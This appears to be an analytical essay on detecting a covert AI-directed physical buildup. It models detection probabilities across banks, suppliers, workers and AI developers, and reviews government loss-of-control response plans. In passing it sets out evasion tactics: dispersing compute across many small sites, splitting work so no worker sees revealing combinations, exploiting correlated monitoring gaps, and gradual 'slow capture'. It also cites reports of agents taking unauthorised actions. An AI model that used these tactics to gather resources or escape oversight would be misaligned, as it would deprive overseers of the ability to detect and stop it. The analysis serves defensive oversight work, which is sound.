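An underwater data centre would be much easier to detect during construction than in operation, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Once a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents was running, heat sensors would be unlikely to find it outside shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only a little better. Building the cluster would require pressure-proof hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines, and only 14 to 17 countries have shipyards that can build such submarines. Of about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, perhaps 20 to 30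 could lay the power cable, and commercial ships of this kind broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a disguised or underground site on land more likely.

The same argument also applies on land. A half-built site has cranes, deliveries and workers who go home in the evening, while a finished one may have only a locked door. If nobody notices the site during construction, they may be less likely to notice it just as it becomes useful.

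### Governments that own land and an AI that rents it

A government can close off a valley, post soldiers around it and imprison anyone who talks. It can refuse inspectors, as Syria did for months after the bombing, and it doesn't need a local permit. Nearly all the people who dug out Fordow or wired Natanz worked under a government with these powers.

An AI would have to rent what a state can provide for itself, or do without it. A landlord can enter the site, the electricity company can see how much power it uses, and a fire inspector can ask to come in. Police can get a warrant if someone gives them grounds. An electrician can leave for a better-paid job and tell people about the old one. In these respects, the length of time states kept sites secret should overstate how long an AI could hide one of the same size.

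But the states also had opponents looking for their secret sites. American and Israeli intelligence watched Syria and Iran for years, using satellites, informants and large budgets, and still needed two to six years to recognise the three sites in the table. An unknown furniture company in Ohio would start with no such attention, because nobody has a list of suspected AI tenants and foreign intelligence services would have no particular reason to take satellite images of its building.

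Aum is the closest match, since it was a private group that bought land, used front companies and operated under the law of a country with a free press. Its plant went unrecognised for more than a year despite hostile neighbours. An AI would lack some of Aum's protections. Aum's members were devoted, lived on the site and rarely spoke to outsiders, and officials hesitated to interfere with a religion. Hired workers would not have the same loyalty. But Aum drew attention to itself by murdering its critics, attacking a city and leaking chemicals into a field. A better-run project could have stayed hidden longer with the same neighbours.

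Nuclear programmes are also an imperfect comparison because an AI's buildup could be much smaller. A nuclear programme needs rare equipment and hundreds or thousands of people, many of them specialists, so a foreign intelligence service has many chances to recruit an informant. If an AI needed only a few rooms of ordinary machines, Iran's 17 years of undeclared research might be a better precedent than the two years that the plant at Natanz stayed hidden.

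### One large site or many small ones

Satellite analysts would find one building with 10,000 H100-equivalents far more easily than a hundred buildings with 100 each, although the total computing power is the same. The single building stands out because of its cooling and power use, while none of the hundred looks odd from above.

The hundred buildings leave more traces elsewhere, however. They need a hundred leases, electricity accounts and internet connections, and somebody has to let in the delivery driver at each. Suppose one large site has a 50% chance of discovery in a year. If the small sites are discovered independently, the chance that at least one of the hundred comes to light reaches the same level when each has a chance of only 0.7%:

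1 − (1 − 0.007)^100 ≈ 50%

Dispersal therefore reduces the risk that any site is discovered only if each small site is more than 70 times as hard to notice as the large one. That may be true of detection by satellite, but it is less likely for an electrician, who sees much the same racks of computers in a small room as in a large hall.

Maintenance increases the number of people involved. Teague and colleagues cite a training run in which Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Restarting software fixes some faults, but others require a person to replace a part or reseat a cable. At the same rate, 164 sites of 100 chips would each have a fault about every three weeks. A single technician could not cover them all if they were far apart, so the project would need many part-time helpers, each of whom would know a site's address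 and have its keys. The helpers would also need spare parts, and a failure at one site could delay work at the others.

Dividing work among many suppliers also creates more shipments. Khan's network used suppliers and workshops in several countries, which kept most of them from seeing the whole project, but the parts still had to travel to the customer. The seizure of one cargo gave investigators physical evidence linking a factory in Malaysia to a programme in Libya.

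The most important question is whether finding one site leads to the rest. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that it often would. MIRI, a nonprofit that has proposed an international agreement to halt advanced AI development, considers an operation that trains a model across many separate sites. Because the sites have to exchange data, inspectors at one of them may find evidence that links it to the others. MIRI thinks its combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. But it assumes that the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion under its agreement, a power that no one has today. Without that power, local police who found one room of computers might see no crime and close the case.

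Sites that only store materials or assemble parts do not need to exchange data continuously, so they would be harder to link through network traffic. Investigators would have to look instead for a shared supplier, bank account or delivery driver, or, if a hosted model coordinated the sites, for its developer's records.

Some projects also can't be made small. Even if the gases in Vermeer's warming scenario were divided among a thousand secret plants, each plant would account for several hundred thousand tons.

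## The combined chance and speed of detection

A covert physical buildup would face several checks and stay hidden only if it got past all of them. The table compares the six detection points. "No figure" means that none of the audits, studies and company reports described above provides one.

| Detection point | Coverage | Detection rate | False positives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | No figure | No figure | No figure | Under a month to about four months in disclosed incidents |
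| Hiring platforms | No figure | 51 of 51 bad posts, in a trial on the data behind the rules | 1 of 252 harmless posts, in the same trial | No figure |
| Banks and payment firms | At most 8% of transaction volume at TD Bank | No figure | About 24 in 25 alerts led to no report | No figure |
| Export officials | 1 in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong | No figure | No figure | Up to about a year in one chip-smuggling case |
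| Suppliers of sensitive goods | 69 of more than 700 DNA suppliers screen visibly | 2 of 38 DNA suppliers refused a test order | No figure | No figure |
| Workers | No figure | No figure | No figure | Median of 12 months for workplace fraud, 23 for fraud by owners and executives |

Fourteen of the table's 24 cells have no figure, and no row is complete. The ten available figures come from fraud, smuggling, DNA orders and similar cases, because nobody has a confirmed AI-directed buildup to measure. The DNA test is probably the most useful entry. The testers placed complete orders with suppliers that may or may not have screened them, so the 5% refusal rate already combines coverage and detection rate.

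The longest delay in the first row comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a security company executive. According to the column, Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party.

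### From one event to five hundred

An event can be anything a check might pick up, such as a wage payment, a delivery or a job advert. With coverage c and detection rate d, one event raises a flag with a chance of c × d and passes unnoticed with a chance of 1 − c × d. If events are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance that n events all pass unnoticed is

(1 − c × d)^n

Suppose the checks examine 1% of events and recognise half of the bad ones among them. For 100 events the formula gives

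(1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 61%

A flag helps only if somebody understands it and acts on it. If that happens with only 5% of flags, the chance per event falls from 0.5% to 0.025%.

| Events | Chance that none raises a flag | Chance that none leads to action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 98% |
| 500 | 8% | 88% |

All three inputs are illustrative. The 1% is far too high for export checks and probably too low for a developer that hosts the model. The 5% is close to the 4% of suspicious-activity reports that drew a follow-up from law enforcement at the median large US bank.

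Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one has the same effect. Doubling coverage means examining twice as many payments or shipments, while raising the share of flags that somebody understands from 5% to 10% may only require more analysts or better questions. If the true values are close to these, follow-up is the cheapest input to improve.

### How long a project stays hidden

To turn events into time, suppose the small warehouse project produces 20 events a month. At 0.5% per event, the monthly detection rate is about 10%. If this rate, r, stays constant, the chance that the project is still hidden after t months is

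e^(−r × t)

This falls to one half when t equals ln 2 ÷ r, or about 0.69 ÷ r, which is the median time to detection.

| Monthly detection rate | Median time to detection | Chance of staying hidden for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (every flag leads to action) | 7 months | 30% |
| 0.5% (5% of flags lead to action) | 11.6 years | 94% |

The last column matters most if the builders need a year to finish. Any delay between the event and its recognition adds to the total detection time. A bank, for instance, may take more than three months to file its report, so even a very high monthly rate cannot bring the total close to zero.

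The detection rates of independent checks add up. If banks contributed 1% a month, suppliers 1% and workers 2%, the total would be 4% a month and the median time to detection about 17 months. Without the workers, the median would be 35 months. For comparison, the three-year median for secret weapons programmes corresponds to about 1.9% a month.

A constant detection rate is unrealistic because a site is easier to notice during construction than afterwards. Suppose the rate is 6% a month during six months of building and 1% afterwards. The project then has a 70% chance of getting through construction unnoticed, and its median time to detection is 39 months, compared with 12 months if the rate had stayed at 6%. Checks are therefore much more useful if they work early.

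### When checks fail together

The formula treats 500 payments as 500 independent chances of detection, but they may all go through one bank. TD Bank's monitoring software did not check most wage and supplier payments for years, so a project that banked there could have made thousands of such payments without triggering an alert.

Suppose half of all projects use a bank like that, where the chance of a flag is zero, and the other half face a chance of 1% per event. The average is still 0.5%, as before. But the chance that 500 events all pass unnoticed is now

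0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 50%

Under independence, the chance that everything passes undetected was 8%. In general, for a given average chance per event, variation between projects raises that chance. An estimate that uses average detection rates is therefore too optimistic about detection unless all projects face the same odds.

One missed detection can also make others more likely. Genuine company papers pass checks at the hiring site, the bank and the supplier, and a worker who accepts an explanation for the first odd delivery will probably accept it for the fiftieth. A discovery can lead to more discoveries because it gives investigators a name to search for elsewhere.

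### Why rare cases drown in reports

False positives are an even bigger problem among bank reports than in the earlier example of a million orders. Suppose ten of the 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports from fiscal 2025 concerned AI-directed buildups, and software could pick out 90% of those while wrongly selecting only 1% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a selected report is one of the ten:

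(0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 4,799,990) ≈ 0.02%

That is about one in 5,300. An analyst who opened 20 selected reports a day would need roughly a year to reach the first real one, and might well dismiss it after seeing so many harmless ones.

Recognising all ten instead of nine would hardly help. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 480 false positives, few enough for a small team to work through, and raise the chance that a flagged case is real to roughly one in 54. But nobody can tune software that finely without real cases to test it on.

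Bayes' rule is easier to apply to several signs at once when it uses odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (how common the sign is among hidden projects ÷ how common it is among harmless ones)

The software selects hidden projects 90 times as often as other projects, so being selected raises the odds that a project is hidden from 1 in 480,000 to about 1 in 5,300. An advert for a carpenter is about equally common in both groups, which makes the ratio 1, so even a thousand such adverts leave the odds unchanged.

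### More helpers, weaker signs

An AI might divide the work among many people so that none of them understands it. This adds potential witnesses, but each one sees less.

Suppose a single worker who saw the whole project would have a 30% chance of recognising that something was wrong. If the work is instead divided equally among ten people who don't talk to each other, how the chance of detection changes depends on whether a single fact gives the project away or someone has to combine two.

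| What a worker must see | Chance per worker | Chance that at least one of ten recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| One revealing fact | 3% | 26% |
| Two facts together | 0.3% | 3% |

Dividing the work gains the builder almost nothing if one fact is enough to reveal the buildup, because somebody still sees that fact. A container of nerve agent, for example, is revealing by itself. If recognition takes two facts and a given worker has a 1/10 chance of seeing each, the worker has only a 1/100 chance of seeing both, and the overall chance of recognition falls by nine-tenths. Heavy wiring, for instance, is suspicious only to someone who also knows that the machines in the room are small.

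Security specialists sometimes count on human contact to expose an AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes work at RAND on securing systems so well that even a very capable AI would have to resort to methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. Persuasion may carry that risk when an AI needs a guard to open a door, but this is much less certain when it needs to hire a painter, and no one has measured the risk in either case.

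Dividing the work also has drawbacks for the builder. Ten people need ten sets of instructions and ten payments, and some rejected applicants may remember the interview. If two workers talk to each other, they may combine what they know.

### Who could put the signs together

The hiring site has a record of the furniture company's tradesmen, the bank has a record of its spending without sales, and a dealer has a record of selling it industrial cooling equipment but no wood. Each record has an innocent explanation, but together they indicate that the company isn't making furniture.

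Suppose three firms each notice one sign that appears in 60% of front companies and 2% of honest ones. If the signs are independent, all three appear in

0.02^3 = 0.0008%

of honest companies, or eight in a million. With one front company per million honest ones, about one in 38 companies that show all three signs would be a front. Investigators could visit that many sites. The price is that all three signs appear in only 22% of front companies, so the search would miss most of them. The eight is also too low, since a badly run honest start-up may lose money and place strange orders at the same time.

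Few organisations could make this comparison. A developer that hosts the AI model may already have all the relevant information in one conversation. The FBI can search suspicious-activity reports, takes tips from the public and will receive flagged DNA orders under the new US policy. However, hiring sites and machine dealers do not routinely send it records. A slide in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as an exchange among AI developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Banks, hiring sites and suppliers would also have to take part for that exchange to reveal a physical project.

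The law also keeps the records apart, mostly for good reasons:

- A US bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, except to the authorities and in a few other cases. Section 314(b) lets banks compare suspicions with each other, but not with a hiring site or a dealer.
- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops communications services from volunteering the content of private messages. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, which a half-finished workshop would not meet.
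- The European Union's data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data for a new purpose. A company's name is usually not personal data, but the names of its workers are.

These rules protect people who have done nothing wrong, and a search that compared everybody's jobs, payments and purchases would mostly expose such people. A narrower arrangement could use customer codes like those that would let DNA suppliers match their refusals. Each firm would send a code to an intermediary only when its own staff had found something odd, and the intermediary would learn the customer company's identity only if codes from different sectors matched. Anyone could reverse simple codes based on company numbers by trying every number, but stronger cryptographic methods exist. Giving a machine dealer a reason to look for oddities is harder.

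AI-assisted analysis could help most with the reports that nobody opens. Software could read all 4.8 million, connect different spellings of one company's name and draft questions for an analyst to ask. If the software raised the share of flags that somebody understands and acts on from 5% to 50%, the chance that none of 500 events led to action would fall from 88% to 29%. However, without real examples to learn from, it would have to look for anomalies, which are common in honest young companies.

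An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI it is looking for, particularly if both come from the same developer, which would be another case of checks failing together. US agencies recognised this problem in a list of practices for AI developers, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies say developers should have people verify key facts, cross-check them with models from a different family, and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor.

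### A buildup with nothing to hide

In the model, someone who sees enough will object, but a legal and open project may give nobody a reason to. Officials were right, for example, to let Andon Labs' café in Stockholm proceed. If everyone can see a project and no rule forbids it, coverage is close to 100% but the detection rate is close to zero, so their product is still close to zero. RAND's requirement that an AI influence people without detection would then exclude very little.

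A project may even be popular, since a town may want the jobs and customers may want the product. Gruetzemacher calls one version of this "slow capture", in which people gradually come to depend on AI systems in important sectors, lose the skills to manage without them and let oversight weaken over years. This can happen without anyone lying. An Axios report, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Building AI infrastructure has become so important to the world economy that slowing it could do serious damage, and experts doubt that anyone could switch off all AI systems.

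This objection is correct about the checks, which look for broken rules, false identities and unexplained money. But an open project is easier to stop. Officials know its address and owner and can question its workers. Lawmakers can change the rules at any point during construction, whereas a hidden project may be finished before anyone discusses it.

Visibility is only useful if someone intervenes, though. If officials recognised every dangerous project but stopped one in ten, they would stop as many as if they had recognised only one in ten and stopped all of those. Government plans for a loss of control over AI give some idea of how likely officials would be to intervene.

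#### What would trigger a response

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven warning indicators. Warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. One indicator is the unauthorised acquisition of resources, which explicitly includes recruiting human help. This is the closest any of these plans comes to covering a physical buildup. But the indicator applies only when an AI exceeds its authority, so an agent with a budget and permission to hire would not set it off.

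The practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 have the same limit. They define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise its operator's rules or oversight. Their examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. The practices would cover an agent that started renting warehouses on its own initiative, but not one whose operator had told it to rent them. They are also voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate AI agents.

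Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. In an open buildup, everyone could see the AI gaining resources, and the failure would be not treating this as a risk until too many people depended on the result.

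#### Who could act, and with what powers

More governments seem prepared to detect a problem than to respond to one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information.

| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | Around 40% |
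| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 of 24 |

The assessment covers published arrangements, so it can't show how well they would work. A country might also have plans that it keeps secret.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, notes that California and New York require developers to report incidents, but that there is no US federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), it has 120 days to report, and its tasks include recommending ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should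 build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) was still urging it in December to prepare for the worst case.

Jarvis (2026), a minister, told parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the British government includes loss-of-control scenarios in an internal register of AI risks. The government's National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, a label that fits a slow buildup better than "sudden emergency" would. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers new legislation necessary. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises the think tank's proposals, which would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis.

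Opponents of emergency powers have a reasonable case. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many US states define a disaster broadly enough to let a governor seize private property over an AI scare. It calls for objective, verifiable findings before a governor can use such powers, so a developer's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. That safeguard would protect honest businesses, but it would also protect an open buildup for as long as the only thing to find was a successful company. Time limits are a further obstacle because slow capture takes years. Pennsylvania, for example, caps emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

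#### Whether the measures would reach hired people

Gruetzemacher's plan is the most specific about how to stop an AI. It targets five things an AI needs to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. The plan divides responses into three classes. Class 0 is limited to measures at a single facility, such as isolating one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or computing more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could harm billions of people.

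The five targets include neither hired workers nor money. An AI that worked through people would need few robots, and disabling them would not stop workers who already had their instructions. Cutting networks would separate the AI from its workers but would also severely disrupt everyone else. Freezing the company's bank account or telling the workers who they were working for would be much less disruptive, so a plan to stop this kind of project should include both.

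The three classes partly support the case for visibility. Closing one known building is a Class 0 measure, and Class 1 becomes necessary only after the project has spread. Learning an address early could therefore avoid a much larger response, if somebody is willing to act on it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside the plan and expects the response to work even if detection works poorly. That seems too hopeful for a slow buildup, because poor detection would give the project time to spread and become much harder to stop.

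Ordinary government powers may be more useful than emergency ones while a project is small. A fire inspector can enter a workshop without a declared emergency, and a planning office can ask what a building is for before approving the drawings. Neither can close a legal business just because an AI runs it, so a government that wanted that power would have to write the rule before the building became important.
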